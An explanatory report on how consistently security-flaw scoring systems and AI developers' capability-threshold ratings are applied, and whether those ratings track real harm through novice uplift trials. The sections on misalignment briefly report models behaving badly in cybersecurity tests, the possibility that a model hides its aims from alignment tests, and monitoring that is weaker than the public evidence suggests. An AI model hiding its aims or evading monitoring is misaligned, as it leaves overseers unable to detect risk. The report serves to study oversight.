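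Low agreement between these systems is weaker evidence of unreliability than low agreement between two CVSS raters. CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures the likelihood of exploitation, so a flaw can correctly score high on one and low on the other. The comparison does show that a team's choice of system largely determines which flaws it fixes first.

The study also shows how much SSVC depends on the question about mission, because it includes the result for each possible answer. Of the 13 flaws in the KEV catalog, SSVC put five in Track and eight in Attend if the affected systems had low importance, but all 13 in Act if they had high importance. One team rated all the flaws, so the study has no data on agreement between SSVC raters.

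### Whether 0.5 is a fair test

In a separate test, the researchers looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog. Only 244 (19.9%) had reached 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 275 (22.4%) had no score before then. The researchers concluded that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool".

A cut-off of 0.5 is too strict for a forecast of rare events. If a model gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each and attackers exploit 100 of them, the forecast was exactly right, even though none of the 100 reached 0.5. EPSS gave the n8n flaw a probability of only 0.035 a week after publication, but that still put it in the top 5% of recent flaws. By day 30 the probability was 0.638.

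The test was generous in another way, because it used the highest score a flaw had reached in any month before its listing. Even so, teams that use 0.5 as their cut-off would have missed four out of five of these flaws. The flaws without a score are a real gap, but attackers may have used many of them before or soon after publication, when no forecast based on public records could have helped.

The researchers also point out that CVSS gave high scores to most of the exploited flaws. But more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws fell in the top three CVSS bands, while four flaws fell in the top three EPSS bands. A fair comparison should use the same number of top-rated flaws from each system.

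### Lists of equal length

Martinuz and Ceravolo did this by making their EPSS and CVSS lists the same length, each with 5% of recent flaws. They drew up both lists 30 days after the flaws were published and counted the entries added to KEV over the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to KEV | On the EPSS list | On the CVSS list | On neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
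| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, and CVSS did slightly better in early 2026. The two lists for 2025 had 1,919 flaws each, but only 268 flaws were on both. More than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither list. All the EPSS forecasts came from version 4, so the study does not test version 5.

The CVSS result also depended on who supplied the scores. About 60% of the flaws in each period had a score from an organisation other than the NVD. Without those scores, the CVSS list included only one of the 40 later KEV entries from 2025 and none of the 11 from 2026. Teams that rank by CVSS therefore already rely heavily on vendors and other outside scorers, and NIST's decision to stop routinely adding a second score will increase that reliance.

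### The tie at 9.8

Flaws tied at 9.8 took up most of the CVSS list for 2025. Only 241 flaws scored higher, which left 1,678 places for 3,743 tied flaws, and the researchers filled those places by publication date.

Three of the flaws above 9.8 later entered the KEV catalog, as did six of those tied at 9.8, which is why the list could have caught anywhere from three to nine. If the researchers had filled the places at random, the average would have been

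3 + 1,678 × 6 / 3,743 ≈ 5.7.

Ties caused almost no problem for EPSS because its probabilities are much finer than CVSS scores. Seven flaws tied for the last three places on its 2025 list, and CISA later listed none of them. Even with the best possible choice among its tied flaws, CVSS would have caught nine flaws, compared with 16 for EPSS.

The result for early 2026 depended on how the tie was broken. Ordering by date filled the CVSS list with flaws published by February 11, so a flaw that scored 9.8 in March could not make the list. By luck, three of the four tied flaws that CISA later listed were published by that date. Choosing among the tied flaws at random would have caught 2.6 flaws on average, slightly fewer than the three that EPSS caught.

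A real team with a policy of "fix the top 5% by CVSS score" would face the same problem, perhaps without noticing it. Which vulnerabilities it fixed would depend mostly on how its software orders equal scores.

### What 40 cases and 11 cases can support

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests because the flaws may not be independent. For example, attackers might exploit several flaws in one product during the same campaign. A rough calculation is still possible if we treat the flaws as independent. In 2025, 14 of the later KEV entries were only on the EPSS list and three were only on the CVSS list. If the two systems were equally good, each of these 17 flaws would be equally likely to be on either list, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that EPSS was better at this task in that period.

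The corresponding counts for early 2026 are one and two, too small to be evidence either way. EPSS caught 27% of the 11 later entries, down from 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 57%, so the drop could easily be chance.

The size of the list also matters. For 2025, EPSS caught more than CVSS when the list was 1% or 10% of all flaws. However, its lead at 1% was only eight to five, and a different choice among the tied flaws could have reversed it.

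### The KEV catalog as a record of attacks

These tests use KEV entries as evidence of attacks, while the developers of EPSS use sensor data. The two records overlap little. Jacobs and colleagues found that the KEV catalog contained only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. That month, sensors recorded attempts on only 53% of the flaws in the catalog.

The two records can differ without either being wrong. A careful attack on one government agency can put a flaw in the catalog without setting off any sensor in the EPSS data, while a criminal who tries an old exploit on thousands of machines can set off many sensors without breaking into anything. But the choice of record greatly affects how good a forecast looks. EPSS had a precision of 78.5% in its developers' test, but only 0.83% (16 of 1,919) in Martinuz and Ceravolo's. The latter test also left out older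 flaws and those already in the catalog, so there were far fewer exploited flaws to find.

The catalog's dates are also a problem, because they show when CISA listed a flaw, not when attacks began. CISA had recorded active attacks on the n8n flaw by March 3, 2026, but did not add it to the catalog until March 11. Many other flaws enter the catalog soon after publication. Of the flaws published in the 2025 period, CISA had listed 70 within a week and 92 within 30 days, and it listed another 40 over the following 180 days. The main test therefore leaves out most of the flaws that CISA eventually listed. When the researchers moved the decision to seven days after publication, EPSS caught 23 of 60 later entries and CVSS caught 14, with a possible range of eight to 21.

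The catalog is even less suitable for testing SSVC, because an analyst who sees a flaw listed there will answer "Active" to SSVC's first question. CISA (2022) reports that the first entries, in November 2021, came from its own use of SSVC.

CISA's directive of June 2026 makes gaps in the catalog more costly. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadlines, which depend on a two-way answer for each of the directive's four factors. For a flaw that gives total control but that attackers cannot automate, like the one in n8n, the deadlines are:

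| | Not in the catalog | In the catalog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine not reachable from the internet | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Machine reachable from the internet | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |

The new tree leaves out the mission and safety questions that SSVC's designers could not agree on. Anyone can look up whether a flaw is in the catalog, so raters should agree more often. But the reminder system and the hospital's test results now get the same deadline, and a flaw that attackers use without CISA's knowledge can wait until the next upgrade.

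### Combining severity and likelihood

EPSS does not measure damage, so it ranks a likely attack that does little damage above an unlikely one that would do severe damage. Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can multiply them by its own damage estimates, provided it also allows for the difference between the chance of an attack somewhere and the chance of an attack on its own machines. CVSS scores cannot supply the damage estimates, since they only rank flaws.

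Hellsten and colleagues, some of whom work for the defence company Lockheed Martin, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the company's own IronMiner score on 659 records of flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. SSVC put 621 of the records (94%) in its Track category, so it did little to separate them. EPSS and IronMiner, which both aim to measure exploitation, had a rank correlation of 0.77 on the 113 flaws with complete scores, while SSVC had only weak correlations with the other systems. The researchers reasonably conclude that disagreement does not show that any one system is wrong. They did not test which system best identified the flaws that attackers use.

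They propose combining three of the systems into one priority score:

Priority = CVSS × (SSVC / 10) × (1 + EPSS)

The researchers' formula assigns 2 to Track, 5 to Track*, 8 to Attend and 10 to Act. These numbers are arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and they largely determine the result. Moving a flaw from Track to Act multiplies its priority by five, while raising its EPSS score from 0.001 to 0.01, which means an attack is ten times as likely, increases its priority by less than 1%. The formula brings back the arithmetic on ordered categories that SSVC's designers had set out to avoid.

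The CERT/CC post suggests a simpler way to combine EPSS and SSVC. If a team's network resembles those that supply the EPSS data, the team can treat a high EPSS score as a reason to choose "Public exploit code" or "Active" for SSVC's first question. The team still has to decide what counts as high, and someone has to judge how much the affected system matters.

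## Whether assessors agree on AI capability levels, 2023 to 2026

AI developers, like SSVC's analysts, use judgments expressed in words to decide what to do. They describe a dangerous level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and judge each new model against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares a dozen developers' policies and finds that most contain such thresholds.

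Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first version tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and promised to pause development if the company could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do, and separately lists stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to adopting alone.

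### The wording of two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, which Anthropic calls CB-1, concerns help with known kinds of weapon. OpenAI has a threshold called "High" for cyberattacks, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes from the framework's second version. Both contain several phrases that two careful assessors could read differently:

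| Threshold | Phrase | What the assessor has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, biology | "significantly help" | How much easier the model makes the task, and compared with what |
| | "basic technical backgrounds" | Who counts (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate science degree) |
| | "create/obtain and deploy" | Whether help with one stage is enough if the person would fail at another |
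| | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How likely the damage has to be, and how large |
| OpenAI, cyber | "existing bottlenecks" | What limits attackers today |
| | "automating" | How much human help the model may receive |
| | "reasonably hardened targets" | How well defended a test network has to be |
| | "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Which flaws an attacker would have a use for |

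The last phrase is hard to interpret because attackers never use the great majority of severe flaws. A model that can exploit hundreds of flaws in obscure software might meet the threshold under one reading but not another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the cyber threshold "pretty vague" and points out that it leaves a gap, because AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

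Developers also set different thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The definition does not include deploying the weapon or causing catastrophic damage. A model could therefore reach High but not CB-1, even if both companies applied their own definitions correctly. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

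Anthropic defines its higher biological threshold, CB-2, more precisely. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the experts number in the hundreds, and the weapon's effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world that has only the AI models of 2023. These details leave less room for interpretation, but an assessor still has to decide when a model "can functionally substitute" for a person.

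### Who decides, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

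Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that analyse a model's abilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a second set of levels, Tracked Capability Levels, to its existing Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

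Assessors rely on a mixture of test results and expert opinion, with no formula for turning these into a rating. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The wording of the High threshold gives no way to determine whether a score of 76% meets it. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

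Anthropic's rules require a full external review of a Risk Report only if the company has both concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and removed important information from the public version. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model falls below the threshold, the rules therefore don't require anyone outside the company to check that decision. The Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic has so far sought several that its policy did not require.

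### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Developers increasingly apply safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without concluding that it has. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. By August it was also treating its models as having crossed the lower biological threshold, according to the brokerage Webull.

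OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Later, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a newer model had reached Critical, the level above. It cited test results and expert assessments.

Such a rule can lead assessors to agree on what to do even if they disagree about the model. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause losses 50 times the cost of applying them. The safeguards are then worth applying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, so two assessors who put that chance at 5% and 40% would both apply them. Microsoft's bug bar had the same effect when it required teams to fix a flaw whichever of three ratings it received.

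The rule moves the cut-off to a lower probability but doesn't remove it. Assessors who put the chance at 1% and 3% now disagree about what to do, and people are not good at telling such small probabilities apart. The rule also hides disagreement from outsiders, who see the same safeguards whether the company's experts were nearly certain or evenly split. It works best when the next level's safeguards are ready and not too burdensome. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical one during development as well, so acting on a doubt about Critical is much more burdensome.

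### Automated research: three views of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to being numerical. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the policy's example, if more computing power and better algorithms would normally improve AI by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate would mean a factor of 81.

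In early November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3 (reported by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If these figures described the overall rate of progress, the factor of 9 would become 65 at the central estimate, just short of the threshold, and 729 at the upper one, far beyond it.

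But the threshold is about progress, and faster research does not necessarily mean equally fast progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could also refer to "doubling the productivity of researchers". For just over five weeks before that, two assessors could have accepted the same evidence and reached opposite ratings because they read the sentence differently.

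The best estimate was so close to the threshold that assessors reached different conclusions. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model in November, had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", so the two organisations may have disagreed about the threshold.

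Access to evidence may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos 5.1 in September, stated that the model was speeding up the company's research in line with existing trends, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's assessment. For the November review, METR saw the private version of the Risk Report and extensive non-public data.

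In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

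### Misalignment: the same answer for different reasons

Anthropic also rates the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were.

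In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. According to Webull, the company said that its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low". The new rating therefore depended on a judgment about how much doubt to add, and another assessor might have added more or none.

METR examined the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its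 methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Red Hat and two independent analysts had similarly given the runC flaw the same score for different reasons. This did little harm because the flaw, unlike AI models, was not going to change. If limited ability is the main reason a model's risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve, whereas a rating based on good safeguards could stay the same. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the models of July 2026 and disagree sharply about their successors.

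### Biology: agreement about the model, doubt about the test

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed. The evidence he quotes from the company's system card is mixed. Teams worked on two difficult scenarios with the model's help, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

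An assessor who gave most weight to the time saved might judge a model to be close to the threshold, while one who looked at feasibility would judge it to be far away. Mowshowitz describes such judgments as "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, which Anthropic had not made clear. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. Each model does a little better than the last, so each comparison suggests that nothing fundamental has changed, until some model overcomes the remaining weaknesses.

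His agreement is weak evidence that the rating is reliable, because he read Anthropic's conclusion and its own account of the tests before forming his view. METR's reviewers had more information, but they too started from Anthropic's argument. Neither he nor METR's reviewers gave a blind second rating, in which an assessor sees the evidence but not the first assessor's answer.

### Asking experts for probabilities

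Studies that ask experts for probabilities can reveal disagreement that a yes-or-no threshold hides. For example, assessors who estimate 4% and 40% might both answer "not yet" to a threshold question. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking problems for AI models, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a cyber risk scenario.

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. These medians don't measure how closely the experts agreed, because widely spread answers can have the same median as identical ones.

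One of those abilities was matching a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but researchers found that a model released in April 2025 could already do it. Most of the experts were therefore wrong about something that a test could settle in days. It is much harder to test whether a novice could complete a weapon with a model's help.

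### Definitions with worked cases

Research on CVSS suggests several ways to make AI capability ratings more consistent, though each fits AI imperfectly. Written definitions alone did not settle arguments over CVSS scores, and FIRST also publishes scored examples. AI developers could likewise publish borderline cases with the correct rating and the reason for it. For OpenAI's cyber threshold, one case might be a model that breaks into a network unaided when its software is outdated, but needs hints from a person when the software is up to date. Assessors would then know whether a network with outdated software counts as "reasonably hardened" and whether needing a hint rules out "automating".

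FIRST could draw its examples from tens of thousands of known flaws, but an AI developer has only a handful of models, and each new one may fail or succeed in ways that no earlier case covers. Detailed examples in biology could also help someone trying to build a weapon. A past case is a useful precedent only while the threshold's wording stays the same. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, clarified the threshold for automated research in April and revised the threshold for novel biological weapons in May.

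### Publishing the parts of a judgment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does for misalignment roughly what a vector does for a CVSS score, by dividing the argument into eight main claims. Claim 3, for example, is that severe misalignment which the company has not noticed, and which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
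- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The company's alignment tests suggest that it is unlikely.

A reviewer who distrusts the alignment tests can reject the fourth claim and assess what the other three still support, which depends on whether the four claims are independent. If a model can hide its aims from every kind of test, the first and fourth claims could fail together, because earlier models might have hidden their aims too.

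Publishing a component rating is less useful if the evidence for it stays secret. Anyone could read curl's source code and dispute its CVSS vector, but outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's monitoring logs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that what outside evaluators find should be published as fully as possible (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She thinks companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She adds that if evaluators publish only an overall verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. She accepts that trade secrets will prevent complete openness, and that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie.

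### Separate ratings before discussion

Two teams could independently rate a model from the same test results, with the developer's conclusion removed. This method showed how often CVSS users disagree, and it would take fairly little work compared with the tests themselves. Analysing the results would be harder because there are so few models to rate.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall level of risk in its reviews of May, October and November 2026. Even if these reviews had been blind and unrelated, assessors who agree on only 60% of cases would agree on all three 22% of the time (0.6³). Kappa is undefined here because both assessors chose the low end of the scale each time, which makes the agreement expected by chance 100% and the formula zero divided by zero. Distinguishing two good assessors from two who would call any model low-risk requires a case that deserves a different rating.

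Researchers could get more cases by splitting each assessment into parts or by writing fictional test reports that range from harmless to alarming. Ratings of the fictional reports would show whether assessors understand the threshold in the same way, but not how they would rate a real model with months of evidence to review and a product launch pending.

Companies also tend to make these decisions through discussion, which produces one answer and no record of how much people disagreed at the start. Discussion can correct errors, since someone may know a fact that the others missed, but it can also spread the most senior person's mistake to everyone else. If each panel member wrote down a probability before the meeting, the company could keep the benefits of discussion and still measure the disagreement.

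### Rating the same model again

When CVSS users rated the same flaws again nine months later, 43% of their severity levels changed. An AI developer could test its own assessors the same way by giving them an old model's file again, but they would probably recognise it. A CVSS user may score hundreds of flaws in nine months and forget the details, but few people who helped decide whether to release a famous model will forget their decision. Removing the model's name and mixing its results with those of other models would help a little.

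Ordinary reassessments don't show how consistently an assessor treats identical evidence, because the evidence changes between them. METR produced a review and an update to it in May, but the update responded to changes that Anthropic planned to make to its report. Anthropic's change in rating from "very low" to "low" also followed new incidents.

### Raters from outside the company

A developer that rates its own model has the same conflict of interest as a vendor that scores its own software, with far more at stake in a single rating. NIST once routinely supplied a second CVSS score, and METR is the nearest equivalent for AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because one assessor examined all four companies, differences between their results are less likely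 to come from assessors interpreting the same wording differently.

An outside assessor depends on the company for evidence, and sometimes for permission to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The NVD's analysts often had little information about a flaw, but they never needed the vendor's permission to publish a score.

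Anthropic's policy requires that formal external reviewers have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on the report's information, its reasoning and any claims they dispute, which is closer to peer review than to a new rating of the model. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is even less independent because the report is about Claude models.

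An Illinois law will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether these audits serve as second ratings will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review, but its policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a decision about CB-2 without judging whether the model had crossed that threshold.

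## Whether AI capability ratings track real harm, 2025 to 2026

Two assessors can agree that a model is dangerous and both be wrong. Allodi and Massacci could check CVSS scores against 1,277 flaws that attackers had used, but nobody has a list of disasters caused with AI. A test of AI capability ratings therefore has to follow a chain of steps between a model's test results and any harm:

1. The model scores well on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks.
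2. Experts judge from this and other evidence that it could help someone do harm.
3. People who use the model become better at the harmful task. Researchers call this improvement uplift.
4. Someone tries to misuse the model.
5. The attempt causes harm.

Biology has many benchmark scores and a handful of uplift trials, but hardly any public evidence about the last two steps. In cybersecurity, developers have documented real misuse.

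### Four cautious ratings

By early 2025, models scored very well on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Between May and August, the three leading US developers responded by strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explain the first three decisions in this table. OpenAI gave the same reason for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent.

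| Model | What the developer did | What it had concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Applied stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 | Had not determined whether the model needed them |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Treated the model as High | Had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Added safeguards when the model reached an early-warning level | Needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level |
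| GPT-5 (August) | Treated the model as High | Same as for ChatGPT agent |

The evidence behind these decisions was mixed. ChatGPT agent scored above OpenAI's earlier models but below the median PhD scientist on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures. Seven experts who tried a version without the usual refusals thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students with laboratory experience. They expected a lack of practical skill to hold beginners back.

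### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for that lack. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

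From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
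| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| All three core tasks, estimated from a statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A "typical" task of this kind, estimated from the same model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. The difference is not significant, but the interval is very wide. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The last two rows pool evidence from all the tasks, which makes them more sensitive, but they deserve less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

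The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. It had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group completed that task, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%. Under a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

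### What the trial implies for the ratings

The trial does not show that the developers' ratings were wrong, because none of the three companies had concluded that its model crossed the threshold. They applied safeguards because they could not rule it out. That can be sensible even if most such models turn out to be harmless, but only strong evidence of no effect could refute such a precautionary rating, and this trial did not provide it.

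The trial's participants fit Anthropic's description of people with "basic technical backgrounds" fairly well, since half studied biology-related subjects and another third studied other sciences or engineering. But the threshold also covers groups, and a determined group could recruit someone who already knew how to work in a laboratory. The trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help that person.

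Anthropic's threshold does not define "significantly", so a 2.6-fold increase in success, the upper end of the interval, might meet it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker might want help with.

The trial gives no separate result for any of the four rated models. Participants could switch freely between models, so the result covers all the available models together. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout, but GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, and the researchers do not list ChatGPT agent or Deep Think separately.

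The result is still evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the benchmark scores. Models that scored higher than virologists on written questions did not make many beginners competent in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Most experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the success rates before the results were known:

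| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Forecasters with strong track records | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Developers rely on specialists like these when rating models. The trial shows that their judgment needs to be checked against experiments, but a single trial cannot establish that such experts usually overestimate uplift.

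### Other uplift trials

The same generation of models helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

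The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A person can therefore score well on a computer task by passing on the model's answer, but can't keep cells alive that way. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. It also means that a rating based on computer tasks may accurately reflect a model's knowledge but not what its users can do.

Anthropic has run trials that fall somewhere between written answers and laboratory work, in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists results from earlier trials, including an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards, so the ratings put the two models in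 the same order as the trial results. But the trial was part of the evidence for the rating, so it cannot independently confirm it.

Gupta and colleagues, many of them at Amazon, ran a much larger planning study, in which 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and for people who used it to improve an existing plan.

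Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans did not, although experts judged that 19% of the AI-assisted ones showed expert-level instruction from the model. Such a strict rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it can miss a benefit that is smaller or appears in only one of the two situations. The grades are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and an outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. The trial supports less than that, because a small sample and an outlier make uplift harder to rule out. Participants could also use only the model assigned to them, so comparing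 the two groups cannot show what either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

No published laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' seems to have tested any model released after August 2025, including Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other leading models of 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

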